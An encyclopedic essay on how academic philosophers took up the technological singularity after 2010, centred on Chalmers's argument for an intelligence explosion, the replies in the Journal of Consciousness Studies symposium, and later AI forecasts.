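# Academic philosophy and the singularity after 2010

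## What "singularity" meant and how philosophers took it up

The technological singularity, as philosophers have mostly discussed it, is a rapid rise to superintelligence, meaning intelligence about as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Writers also call it an intelligence explosion, because each generation of intelligent systems creates a more intelligent one. The idea dates from around 1960, but for most of the next fifty years science-fiction writers, inventors and internet forum users gave it more attention than universities did.

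Three publications brought the singularity to the attention of academic philosophers. In *The Singularity* (2010), David Chalmers, then at the Australian National University and already well known for his work on consciousness, set out the argument for an intelligence explosion as a series of premises and examined each one. In 2012 the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* followed his paper with a symposium of 26 replies and a response from Chalmers. Springer meanwhile published *Singularity Hypotheses: A Scientific and Philosophical Assessment*, a collection edited by Amnon Eden, James Moor, Johnny Søraker and Eric Steinhart.

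Before philosophers took up the argument, most of its promoters belonged to a loose futurist movement of writers, institutes, conferences and online forums. Academic attention may have made the movement's central claim respectable, whether or not the argument holds. It may also have separated the claim from the movement, so that readers could accept or reject the idea of an intelligence explosion without accepting the rest of the futurists' programme. The two effects are hard to tell apart because Chalmers developed his paper from a talk at one of the movement's conferences.

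### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good had the main idea by the end of the 1950s. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), a report on early neural networks, he wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. Later writers quote the version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It begins by defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. The rest of the argument follows in a few steps, the last two of which Good left largely implicit and Chalmers spelled out.

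1. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than any human can.
4. If humans designed the first ultraintelligent machine, that machine is itself something humans can design. It can therefore design a machine better than itself.
5. The same reasoning applies to the new machine, and to each of its successors.

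If every machine in the series does what it is capable of, the result is a sequence of ever more intelligent machines. The fifth step depends on an assumption that is not in the definition, that greater intelligence continues to bring greater skill at design even at levels far above the human, where nobody has any experience of how the two are related. The argument also doesn't establish how large each improvement will be, so the improvements could keep shrinking and the machines' intelligence could level off. Much of the later dispute over Chalmers's formal premises concerns these two points.

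Good expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and he thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. He opened the paper by stating that human survival depends on building it early. In his best-known sentence, he wrote that people would have nothing left to invent after the first ultraintelligent machine, but only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers's quotation stops just before that condition. Good then remarked that people seldom made this point outside science fiction, in a passage that the blog flyingpenguin transcribes in full in *Good 1964*. He had worried about control from the start, writing in 1959 that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

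### Four senses of one word

Good did not use the term "singularity". The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958 that his colleague John von Neumann had talked of accelerating progress approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the term in its present sense in a 1983 opinion article and spread it with an essay ten years later. The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought it to a mass readership with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). By then people meant different things by it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), sorted these meanings into three schools in a 2007 post for the institute.

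Kurzweil's school holds that technological change accelerates because new technology speeds up the development of more technology. The future will therefore bring more change than people expect, since they expect roughly as much as they have already lived through. A stronger form of the view adds that progress follows smooth, typically exponential curves that are regular enough to forecast. Neither form requires a machine more intelligent than a person. As an example of the school's outlook, a summary on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, claims that the last 200 years saw more technological revolutions than the 20,000 before them.

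Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, treated superhuman intelligence as essential to the singularity. He observed that von Neumann still seemed to have normal progress in mind, and held that without superhuman intellect the world would get only a glut of technical riches. He expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and thought it could come from intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the human mind. He called the event a singularity because people would have to give up their existing models of the world once "a new reality rules". He thought writers of technically careful science fiction had already met this difficulty and felt "an opaque wall across the future".

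Vinge's claim concerns the limits of prediction, and Yudkowsky named this school the event horizon, after the boundary of a black hole. Vinge also expected superhuman minds to create still more intelligent ones at shorter and shorter intervals, so his account overlaps with Good's. But unpredictability and an intelligence explosion could each occur without the other. A single superhuman generation that never built a successor could make the future unpredictable, and people might, in principle, be able to foresee the rough course of an intelligence explosion.

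The remaining school takes its name from the intelligence explosion, the recursive process that Good described. Chalmers called this the core sense of "singularity" and used the word only in that sense. His definition leaves open whether processors also get faster and whether anything goes to infinity. Forethought's later *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes an explosion driven by software alone from one that also needs better chip technology and one that needs expanded chip production as well.

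Chalmers distinguished one more sense, the strictest, which takes the mathematical metaphor literally. In mathematics, a singularity can be a point at which a quantity grows without limit. Such a singularity would be a date by which speed and intelligence had passed every finite level.

### The speed explosion

The clearest route to infinity in a finite time is what Chalmers called the speed explosion. He traced the argument to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff and took his short version of it from an essay that Yudkowsky put online in 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that machines with human-level intelligence take over the designing. These machines run on the processors they design. Their first doubling takes two calendar years. They then think twice as fast, fit two years of work into one, and finish the second doubling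 a year later. The next takes six months and the one after that three, and the total time is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 4 years.

After *n* doublings the machines run 2ⁿ times as fast as at the start, and 4 − 4/2ⁿ years have passed. After ten doublings they are about a thousand times faster, and a day and a half remains before the four-year mark. The twentieth cycle lasts two minutes. Speed passes every finite value before the fourth year ends, but the designers experience two years of work in each cycle, so for them the process never ends.

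In this story, speed increases but intelligence does not. Vinge had illustrated the difference by asking whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for the equivalent of a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight. Chalmers also treated intelligence and speed as independent, so that either explosion could happen without the other. He then combined them by supposing that each two-year cycle also yields a machine 10 percent more intelligent. Intelligence after *n* cycles is then 1.1ⁿ times its starting level. That is only about 2.6 times after ten cycles, but, like speed, it grows without limit within the same four years. Chalmers wrote that such a process would truly deserve the name "singularity".

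Physics forbids this, as Chalmers acknowledged, because relativity and quantum mechanics, or simply a finite supply of energy, limit both quantities. He replied that human thought is probably nowhere near those limits, which leaves room for a rise far beyond human capacity in a fairly short time. But the example has a problem long before it reaches any physical limit, because its arithmetic counts only time spent thinking, and a two-minute cycle would also have to include making the new processors and moving the designers onto them.

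Futurists noticed weaknesses of this kind early. Yudkowsky argued on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for technological optimists, that computer power would go to infinity four years after machine researchers reached human equivalence. The economist Robin Hanson (1996) replied that computer power does not equal smartness and asked for a more detailed argument. Two years later Yudkowsky (1998) told the same list that the passage illustrated positive feedback and did not describe a plausible situation. He wrote that nothing justified assuming endless doublings or machines with exactly human abilities, and that the example left out gains in intelligence. The speed explosion remains useful mostly as a lesson about feedback, and the case for a singularity in Chalmers's sense rests on Good's reasoning.

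### Who discussed the idea before 2010

Chalmers thought the idea should have interested academic philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers, but reported that it had not. Good was an eminent academic, yet few appreciated his article at the time. Later discussion took place largely in internet forums, in popular books and media, and at Singularity Institute workshops. Chalmers suggested that academics might have resisted the idea because of its "highly speculative flavor", and he called their resistance a shame.

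He named four exceptions. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, had written on the subject in 1998 and 2003, and his Future of Humanity Institute had organised activities on it. Hanson had published on it in 2008. The roboticist Hans Moravec had discussed it in *Mind Children* (1988) and again in 1998. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, had written about it in 2005, after organising symposia on superintelligent machines at Indiana in 1999 and at Stanford in 2000.

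Academics and futurists were thus never entirely separate groups. Vinge himself taught in a department of mathematical sciences, and he wrote his 1993 essay for a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre. But no scholarly journal had carried a sustained exchange on the subject in which authors stated the argument in a common form and answered one another's objections. Uziel Awret (2012), in his *Introduction* to the symposium, credited Chalmers with the first detailed and comprehensive philosophical analysis. Chalmers himself was more modest, writing that others had discussed his main themes many times and that he wanted to treat them more rigorously and bring them to philosophers and scientists.

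### From Hofstadter's laboratory to the symposium

Chalmers had come to the idea as a graduate student in Hofstadter's AI laboratory in the early 1990s. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, he recalled feeling that he had thought of it himself, though he suspected that others had influenced him and he knew Moravec's book. He defended the possibility on Australian television in 1996, in a discussion with the AI researchers Rodney Brooks and Doug Lenat. A year later he found the word "singularity" on Yudkowsky's website, along with the idea of a combined explosion of speed and intelligence. The thought that all of human history might converge on a single point fascinated him, and he was a little disappointed that later discussions gave it less attention.

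An invitation to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York prompted Chalmers to work the ideas out. He then took the talk to academic audiences. In 2010 he gave a plenary lecture at the Tucson consciousness conference, held on 12–17 April (Center for Consciousness Studies, *Toward a Science of Consciousness*, 2010). On 10 May he spoke at Oxford, using the title of his forthcoming article (Oxford Martin School, *Lecture*, 2010). Bostrom's institute co-sponsored the Oxford event. The 59-page article appeared later that year. Chalmers thanked six people for comments on it, and three of them, Marcus Hutter, Drew McDermott and Carl Shulman, later wrote or co-wrote replies.

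The symposium began at a party at the end of the Tucson conference, where Awret and Chalmers discussed the plenary lecture and agreed that it would suit a special edition of the journal. Awret, as guest editor, sought responses from philosophers, AI researchers, science-fiction writers, futurists and others, and received enough to fill two issues.

Awret's introduction is unreliable about which replies appeared in which issue. It lists fourteen articles in the first issue, including one by Shulman and Bostrom. Hanson, in *Hutter on Singularity* on his blog Overcoming Bias, counted thirteen in his printed copy. *Journal of Consciousness Studies issue on the Singularity*, which lukeprog (2012) posted on the forum LessWrong on 2 March, also lists thirteen and describes Shulman and Bostrom's article as forthcoming. Oxford's catalogue record for that article, *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*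 (2012), confirms that it appeared in the second issue. Awret's lists also omit two authors whom Chalmers answered, Selmer Bringsjord and Eric Steinhart. Steinhart (2012), in *The Singularity*, says his reply appeared in the second issue, and Bringsjord's must have appeared there too because it was not in the first. Each issue therefore contained thirteen of the 26 replies.

| Issue of volume 19 (2012) | Replies |
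|---|---|
| Numbers 1–2 | Blackmore; Broderick; Dainton; Dennett; Goertzel; Greenfield; Hanson; Heylighen; Hutter; McDermott; Schmidhuber; Tipler; Yampolskiy |
| Numbers 7–8 | Aleksander; Bringsjord; Brown; Corabi and Schneider; Kurzweil; McCorduck; Nunn; Plotnitsky; Prinz; Shanahan; Shulman and Bostrom; Steinhart; Voorhees |

Chalmers's response closed the exchange in the second issue.

The Springer volume took shape over the same months. Steinhart, one of its editors, posted a table of contents, *The Singularity Hypothesis*, dated 25 August 2012. The chapters, including one by the philosopher David Pearce (2012), bear a 2012 copyright line, but the hardcover came out in April 2013, so citations of the book vary between the two years. The volume was separate from the symposium, though Jürgen Schmidhuber, Ben Goertzel and Roman Yampolskiy wrote for both. The journal exchange later became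 a book too, *The Singularity* (Awret, 2016), from Imprint Academic. It combined the two special issues, opening with Chalmers's article and ending with his response.

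## The argument that machines will match and then exceed human intelligence

Chalmers turned Good's reasoning into a numbered argument, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to pick out a premise and defend rejecting it. He first defined three levels of machine intelligence. AI, in his usage, is artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human's. AI+ exceeds the most intelligent human. AI++ is his label for superintelligence. The argument is then short:

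1. Absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.
2. Absent defeaters, if there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Absent defeaters, if there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI++ before too long.

He called the premises equivalence, extension and amplification. The third contains Good's idea of machines that design better machines, but it applies only if the first two are true.

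Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. "Before too long" is the sum of the three intervals, so it also means within centuries, with an extra century or so allowed. Advocates had proposed shorter timescales. Yudkowsky's 1996 essay predicted a singularity by 2021, and Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers thought "within years" was a reasonable guess for the later steps, but he chose decades because the conclusion would be interesting even with the longer limit.

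The time limits are loose, but they matter to the argument. Hanson objected in the symposium that the conclusion was too weak to be significant, because rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually bring intelligence to any level without AI. Chalmers answered that at three points a decade, IQ scores would rise only 90 points in 300 years. That might bring people to the level of AI+, but AI++ would have to exceed human intelligence by as much as a human exceeds a mouse.

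A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to proceed. Chalmers avoided defining it as anything that prevents a singularity, which would have made the conclusion true almost by definition. The conclusion is still conditional on the absence of defeaters, so someone who expects a catastrophe or a permanent ban on AI research can accept every premise and still expect no superintelligence.

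### Why Chalmers measured intelligence by behaviour

The three definitions assume that there is such a thing as intelligence and that people can compare it across very different systems. Chalmers acknowledged that many researchers doubt this. As a fallback, he replaced intelligence with a narrower capacity, such as programming ability, and restated the argument for that capacity and any other abilities that increase with it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected in the symposium that any measure humans devise will be so human-centred that it distorts what it is supposed to measure. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so the conclusion would still matter.

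A different worry is that a machine might act intelligently without having a mind. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle described a man who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding a word. A year later Ned Block described a machine that holds a conversation by looking up stored replies. On their view, even a successful simulation of a human brain need not think or understand anything.

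Chalmers believed that these objections fail, but he designed his argument not to depend on refuting them. He stipulated that intelligence, for this purpose, consists only of behaviour and dispositions to behave, where behaviour means the physical outputs a system produces. A system whose outputs were superintelligent would transform the world whether or not it understood anything. Under this stipulation, the conclusion does not imply that the machines would have minds, and Chalmers discussed their consciousness separately. The stipulation answers critics who accept that a machine could behave as intelligently as a person, but those who think that a machine without understanding, or without a body, would behave less intelligently can still reject premise 1, as several contributors to the symposium did.

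### The emulation argument

Chalmers gave two arguments for premise 1. He came to rely more on the one about brain emulation, which means simulating a brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour.

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate that machine.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

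In the first premise, "machine" means a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. Every other organ of the body appears to be a machine in this sense, and Chalmers saw no reason to think the brain was an exception. He supported the second premise partly by claiming that microphysical processes can be simulated as closely as one likes, and partly by pointing to steady progress in biology and computing. The third premise follows almost directly from the definitions, because an emulation reproduces approximately human behaviour, and behaviour is the measure of intelligence.

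Most of the difficulty lies in the second line, which has two kinds of support. The claim about physics shows at most that emulation is possible in principle, and it could still take ten thousand years. Only the record of progress is evidence about whether people could do it within centuries, and drawing that conclusion requires extrapolating from the record.

Older critics of AI had attacked the idea that the brain works like a computer. J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that humans are more sophisticated than any machine, basing his argument on Gödel's theorem, which states that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus also denied that a computer could emulate human thought. Chalmers replied that AI, as he defined it, need not be a computer. Penrose held that the brain uses quantum processes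 that no algorithm captures, but allowed that they are mechanical, so engineers might build a device that uses them too.

The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord revived this line of argument in the symposium. One of his arguments held that human minds can do more than a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and that AI cannot. Chalmers wrote that Bringsjord's reply gave no argument for the claim about humans. He added that if natural processes did give the brain this extra power, there was no obvious reason why an artificial system could not use them too.

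Chalmers thought the most important remaining objection was that nonphysical processes partly drive the brain and cannot be emulated. He has some sympathy with dualism about consciousness, the view that consciousness is something over and above the physical. But he saw little evidence for the much stronger view that a nonphysical mind affects behaviour in ways no emulation could reproduce, though he did not consider the matter entirely settled.

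### Brains, bodies and complexity

Of the seven contributors whom Chalmers counted as wholehearted sceptics, only Bringsjord, Drew McDermott and Arkady Plotnitsky engaged his arguments in detail. Others feared that AI would leave out some aspect of human intelligence. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield named understanding, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen embodiment, and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn culture.

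According to Awret's summary, Greenfield objected on neuroscientific grounds, denying that the brain is computational and doubting that anyone could emulate it. She granted that replacing neurons with artificial parts makes sense as a thought experiment but considered it "meaningless and unhelpful" in reality. She also stressed that neurons adapt to new situations rather than being fixed components. Chalmers replied that his argument does not equate intelligence with information processing. A reader can substitute "understanding" for "intelligence" throughout, and the emulation argument still gives a reason to expect machines with human-level understanding. He agreed that a simulation would have to include the chemistry by which neurons adapt, and called this a difference in degree.

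That answer works against the claim that emulation is impossible, but it also implies that emulation may take longer to achieve. If neurons depend on a great deal of chemistry, a map of the brain's wiring is only a small part of what an emulation needs. Greenfield's objection is therefore stronger against a forecast of decades than against one of centuries.

In *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), Heylighen argued that intelligence depends on a rich, continuous exchange between a body's senses and movements and the world around it. A closed system, like the brain in a vat in philosophers' thought experiments, could therefore never become intelligent. Chalmers answered that engineers could give an AI a robot body and the company of other intelligent systems, or could simulate a brain's surroundings along with the brain. Simulating the surroundings would need more computing power but would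 leave Chalmers's argument otherwise unchanged.

Heylighen did expect superhuman intelligence, but he thought it would emerge from a self-organising network of people, computers and other technologies, which he called the Global Brain. His disagreement with Chalmers is thus mainly about whether a single artificial system could become superintelligent. He also suggested that a lack of values would slow an intelligence explosion and make it level off. His reason was that values need a rich environment, so Chalmers repeated his earlier answer.

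According to Awret, the cultural theorist Plotnitsky denied that simulations can follow microphysical processes arbitrarily closely, and thought the brain might be too complex to emulate soon. Chalmers appealed to his long timescale in reply. He thought it more than likely that by 2100 people would be able to simulate individual cells, with their connections and plasticity, very well. He allowed a second century for any remaining structure inside neurons and in the brain as a whole, and a third for the body and its environment. He called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates" and admitted they were not science. They were much more cautious than those of Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, who wrote in a 2008 report that emulation might be possible within decades.

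Chalmers also argued that an emulation does not have to be exact. It only has to match the brain's important components to within something like their ordinary random fluctuations. He was replying to Plotnitsky, who had suggested that an exact copy of a person might require repeating the history of the universe from its beginning. The reply meets the objection about physics, provided that intelligence does not depend on details finer than those fluctuations. Nobody has shown that it does, but the proof that it does not would be a working emulation, and Chalmers had only an estimate of when one might exist.

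### The evolutionary argument

Chalmers's other argument for premise 1 starts from the fact that intelligence has already arisen once without a designer.

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, people can produce AI before long.
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

People have foresight, which evolution lacked, so they should be able to produce human-level intelligence much faster. Chalmers recognised that a critic might attribute human intelligence to divine help or enormous luck, so he suggested adding the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. The second premise is then easier to accept, and anyone who thinks evolution needed extraordinary luck has to reject the first.

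In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Carl Shulman, then a researcher at the Singularity Institute, and Bostrom examined the role of luck by comparing two hypotheses. Under Non-hard Intelligence, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life develop human-level intelligence. Under Hard Intelligence, workable designs are so rare that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life develops it. Under either hypothesis, every civilisation that evolves will find that evolution produced intelligence on its planet, because nobody exists on the other planets to report a failure. A survey of lottery winners would likewise find that all of them had bought a winning ticket, and would reveal nothing about the odds.

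Whether our existence is evidence that intelligence evolves easily depends on an unsettled question about how observers should reason. Shulman and Bostrom introduced the question with a story in which God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if tails, each alone in a numbered room. You wake in one of these rooms, knowing all this, and then learn that your number is between 1 and 10.

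One answer uses the self-sampling assumption, that you should reason as if you were a random member of some class of observers, such as all the people in the story. Before you learn your number, heads and tails are equally likely. A low number is certain if the coin landed heads but has only a 1 in 100 chance if it landed tails, so learning that your number is low raises the probability of heads to 100/101. A rival answer adds the self-indication assumption, that your existence is a reason to favour hypotheses with more observers. Tails then starts a hundred times as likely as heads, and learning that your number is low makes the two equally likely.

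These rules give very different results when applied to evolution. Under self-sampling, if the class consists of evolved intelligent beings, the fact that intelligence evolved on our planet supports neither hypothesis, because every member of the class would find the same thing whichever were true. Under self-indication, the odds in favour of Non-hard Intelligence increase by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because it implies that many more planets have observers like us. That could outweigh almost any evidence from biology. Shulman and Bostrom calculated that someone who reasoned this way should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not hard to evolve, even if the biological evidence favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one. They recognised that many people would object to drawing such a strong conclusion about biology from so little observation.

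### Octopuses and the cost of rerunning evolution

Some biological evidence remains useful despite the selection effect. Observers must find that intelligence and everything it required evolved at least once among their own ancestors, but they need not find that any of it evolved twice. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Yet octopuses developed large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows and elephants also became highly intelligent on branches separate from ours. These cases make it less likely that learning and tool use were the steps that needed extraordinary luck.

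Other steps in the evolution of intelligence may still have been hard. The wormlike common ancestor of humans and octopuses already had neurons, which evolved only once on Earth, and it may have had some obscure feature that made later intelligence possible. An octopus's brain may also work in a way that evolution could not have scaled up to human level. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the evolutionary record rules out many ways in which intelligence might have been hard to evolve, and so should somewhat raise our confidence that AI is feasible. Under the self-sampling assumption, the record is still consistent with intelligence being exceedingly hard to evolve.

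They also asked whether engineers could rerun evolution on a computer. They estimated that the world's insects have about 10²⁴ neurons, and raised the figure to 10²⁵ to include all other animals. Simulating that many neurons through a billion years of evolution in one year of computing would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on how detailed the model of each neuron is. The fastest supercomputer at the time ran at 10¹⁶. Computers were improving tenfold about every 6.7 years, so another century at that rate would reach only the bottom of the range, roughly 10³¹. That lower bound also looks too low, since the quantities they list multiply to about 10³⁴.

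Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, because natural selection did not specifically favor intelligence and much of it acted on other traits, such as immune systems. But Shulman and Bostrom could not determine whether this would reduce the computation needed by five orders of magnitude or twenty-five. And if Hard Intelligence is true, engineers might have to simulate vast numbers of planets for intelligence to evolve on one.

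The evolutionary argument does not strictly require rerunning evolution, since people might reach the same result by a quite different route. But it then needs a reason to think that human engineers can solve a problem that evolution solved without great luck. Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that this reason has to come from outside the argument, and that anyone sufficiently optimistic about engineers would not need evolution as evidence.

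Chalmers largely accepted their analysis. He was fairly sympathetic to the self-indication assumption, and he agreed that the selection effect does not undermine the evidence from octopus intelligence. Plotnitsky had also suggested that hundreds of millions of years of evolution might involve more complexity than any artificial process could match, and Chalmers admitted he could not prove otherwise. He therefore gave the evolutionary argument a "secondary role" and rested premise 1 mainly on emulation, since one sound argument was enough.

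### From AI to AI+

Premise 2 concerns the step from a machine about as intelligent as an average person to one more intelligent than anybody. Chalmers expected the first human-level AI to become obsolete soon, as computer products do. He made this more precise by defining an extendible method, a method of making intelligent systems that people can easily improve so that it produces more intelligent ones.

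1. If there is AI, people will have produced it by an extendible method.
2. They will soon have the capacity to extend that method.
3. Extending it will yield AI+.
4. So, absent defeaters, if there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.

Some ways of making an intelligent being are not extendible. Chalmers gave the example of human reproduction, since better sex would not produce geniuses. Brain emulation has a similar limit. A more accurate emulation comes closer to the intelligence of the person it copies, but once the copy is good enough, greater accuracy adds nothing. Faster hardware would not by itself turn the emulation into AI+ either, because Chalmers did not count greater speed as greater intelligence.

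Emulation could still help indirectly. Large groups of fast emulations might do the research that leads to AI+, and scientists might learn from emulated brains how thinking works or modify them to make them more intelligent. But the improvement would have to come from some other method. So the argument that best supports premise 1 describes a kind of AI that does not lead directly to the AI+ of premise 2.

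Machine learning looks much more extendible. Engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer without any new insight into the human brain. Chalmers thought that direct programming and artificial evolution would be extendible for similar reasons, though he doubted that anyone would reach AI by writing the program from scratch. He argued that even if people first produced AI by a method that was not extendible, that AI would soon help them find one that was.

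Chalmers held that the second and third lines follow immediately from the definition of an extendible method, but the third doesn't quite follow. By definition, extending the method produces a more intelligent system. However, AI need only match an average human, while AI+ must surpass the most intelligent one. A method that raised a machine slightly above the average and could raise it no further would be extendible but would never yield AI+. When McDermott doubted that any method is extendible without limit, Chalmers answered that premise 2 needs only a small, finite amount of extendibility. That amount must still be enough to cross the whole range of human ability, and how small it is depends on the measure of intelligence.

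The gap may matter less in practice, because machines develop unevenly. Shulman and Bostrom noted in 2012 that software was already superhuman in many fields, so a machine at just human level in everything was unlikely, except perhaps as an emulation. By the time an AI matched an average person at its weakest tasks, it would probably be far ahead of every person at others. Experience with machine learning since then also favours premise 2. Developers have repeatedly made systems more capable by improving algorithms and training with more computing power, and progress continued after the systems passed the average person at a task.

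The AI researcher Igor Aleksander objected that designing a system more intelligent than humans would require complete self-knowledge and a complete theory of human psychology. Chalmers replied that people could emulate a brain by brute force before they understood it, and that machine learning and artificial evolution might reach intelligence by a route quite unlike the human one. He has proved right on this point, since developers now train systems whose inner workings they only partly understand, and those systems surpass people at many intellectual tasks even though no complete theory of psychology exists.

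An opponent could also suppose that human intelligence is at or near the limit of what is possible, or of what humans can create. Chalmers thought neither very plausible. In a later conversation with Dennett, Edge's *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, he described the hundred billion or so human minds that have ever existed as "just the tiniest corner" of the space of possible minds. The size of that space makes it unlikely that human minds are the most intelligent possible, but it leaves open how hard it would be to get from them to more intelligent ones.

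People might also reach AI+ without building AI first, by enhancing human brains with drugs, genetic changes or implants. Chalmers measured AI+ against present human intelligence and counted a brain with nonbiological parts as artificial, so a sufficiently intelligent person with implants would qualify. He expected this route to be at best a first stage, because biological tissue is slow and the brain's structure may also impose limits.

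### Chalmers's forecast

In 2010 Chalmers wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but gave it a better than even chance of arriving before 2100. He thought the main bottleneck was software and that no one had come close to finding the right algorithms. He also pointed to the field's history, in which every approach had begun with optimistic predictions, many of them reasonable at the time, and had then disappointed people. In the symposium, he still held that the gap between existing and human-level AI might cast doubt on predictions that it would arrive within years, or perhaps within decades, but not on his own premise that it would arrive within centuries.

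Sixteen years on, Chalmers's caution about 2040 looks excessive. As of late 2026, AI models outperform the average person, and often specialists, at well-specified intellectual work such as mathematics and programming. Whether they count as AI in his sense depends on how much weight is given to the things they do badly. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes attempts to measure the remaining gap, including simulated vending-machine businesses and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Models still struggle with such complex real-world tasks. According to the same source, how this messier work differs from well-specified work is one of the biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AI.

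Forecasters now argue over much shorter periods than Chalmers did. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) hosted a discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, who disagreed mainly about the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it at more than 50 percent and expected superintelligence in 2027. Erdil put it at around 20 percent, and his median date for full automation was 2040. Chalmers would still have been surprised by human-level AI by that year, and full automation seems to demand more than matching an average person. Erdil was the more cautious of the two, though few people in 2010 would have called his position cautious. Two AI researchers are not, however, a representative sample.

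Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, went further on a podcast on 25 July 2026, saying that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Experts in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) disagreed because AI could not yet learn while in use or make itself smarter. Their objection bears on premise 3, which concerns self-improvement. Premise 1 requires only that machines match an average human, and the objection does not show that they fall short of that.

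Chalmers's judgement of the routes to AI has held up better than his dates. He doubted direct programming and listed machine learning, which produced the leading systems of 2026, among the open possibilities. His contrast between software and hardware has held up less well, because the new algorithms needed enormous computing power before their capabilities became clear. Progress since 2010 has come from a method he judged extendible. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and emulation, on which he finally rested premise 1, has played no part in that progress.

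## The step from greater-than-human AI to superintelligence

According to Premise 3, once a machine is more intelligent than any person, superintelligence will follow within decades, absent defeaters. Good went from one ultraintelligent machine to an intelligence explosion in a single sentence. Chalmers rebuilt that step as an argument by induction, which mathematicians use to show that something is true of every whole number. They show that it is true of the first number, and that whenever it is true of one number, it is true of the next.

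### A chain of designers

Call the first AI+ system AI₁ and its creator, whether human or artificial, AI₀. The amount by which AI₁ exceeds AI₀ in intelligence is δ, and one system is significantly more intelligent than another if it is ahead by at least δ. Each later system in the series, AIₙ₊₁, is one that AIₙ creates and that is significantly more intelligent than AIₙ. The argument runs:

1. If there is AI+, there is an AI₁.
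2. For every *n* above 0, if there is an AIₙ, then absent defeaters there will be an AIₙ₊₁.
3. If there is an AIₙ for every *n*, there will be AI++.
4. So, absent defeaters, if there is AI+, there will be AI++.

The first line is true by definition, so the argument depends almost entirely on the second. The second line assumes that a system significantly more intelligent than its creator can create something significantly more intelligent than anything that creator could have made. AI₁ is more intelligent than AI₀ by δ, so it can build a machine, AI₂, that is at least δ more intelligent than the best machine AI₀ could have built. Since AI₀ could build AI₁, its best possible machine would be at least as intelligent as AI₁. AI₂ is therefore at least δ more intelligent than AI₁, and the same reasoning then applies to AI₂.

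Chalmers's proportionality thesis holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He considered it the most crucial assumption in the argument, but he needed it to hold only for one class of systems, as long as people can create a greater-than-human AI (AI+) in that class and each member can create a better member. It could also be limited to a certain number of generations, such as 100, if that many are enough to reach superintelligence.

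The induction alone does not establish when superintelligence would arrive. To justify "soon after", Chalmers added that AI+ systems would run on hardware much faster than the human brain, so each step would probably take less time than the step from humans to AI₁. Someone could accept the induction, reject this addition, and expect superintelligence to arrive slowly.

The chain also treats the creator of AI₁ as a single system, although large organisations build advanced AI and draw on decades of other people's research. A machine could be more intelligent than each of its makers and still be unable to do alone what they did together. Hanson made a related point in the symposium, arguing, in Awret's summary, that people should track collective cognitive achievements rather than individual systems when thinking about an intelligence explosion. Anyone who has one AI₁ can run many copies, which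 might close the gap, but the proportionality thesis would then have to be true of groups of machines.

### Steady gains and shrinking gains

Chalmers first defined δ as a difference. Because a critic might deny that any number of such increases would add up to the distance between AI+ and AI++, he allowed δ to be a ratio instead and AI++ to be a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times. Gains then compound, so if each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, the forty-ninth is the first to exceed 100 times the starting level (1.1⁴⁹ ≈ 107). If each generation instead added a fixed tenth of the starting level, reaching 100 times that level would take 990 generations.

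Chalmers also described how the thesis might fail. A 10 percent increase might yield only 5 percent at the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The result is

1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21.

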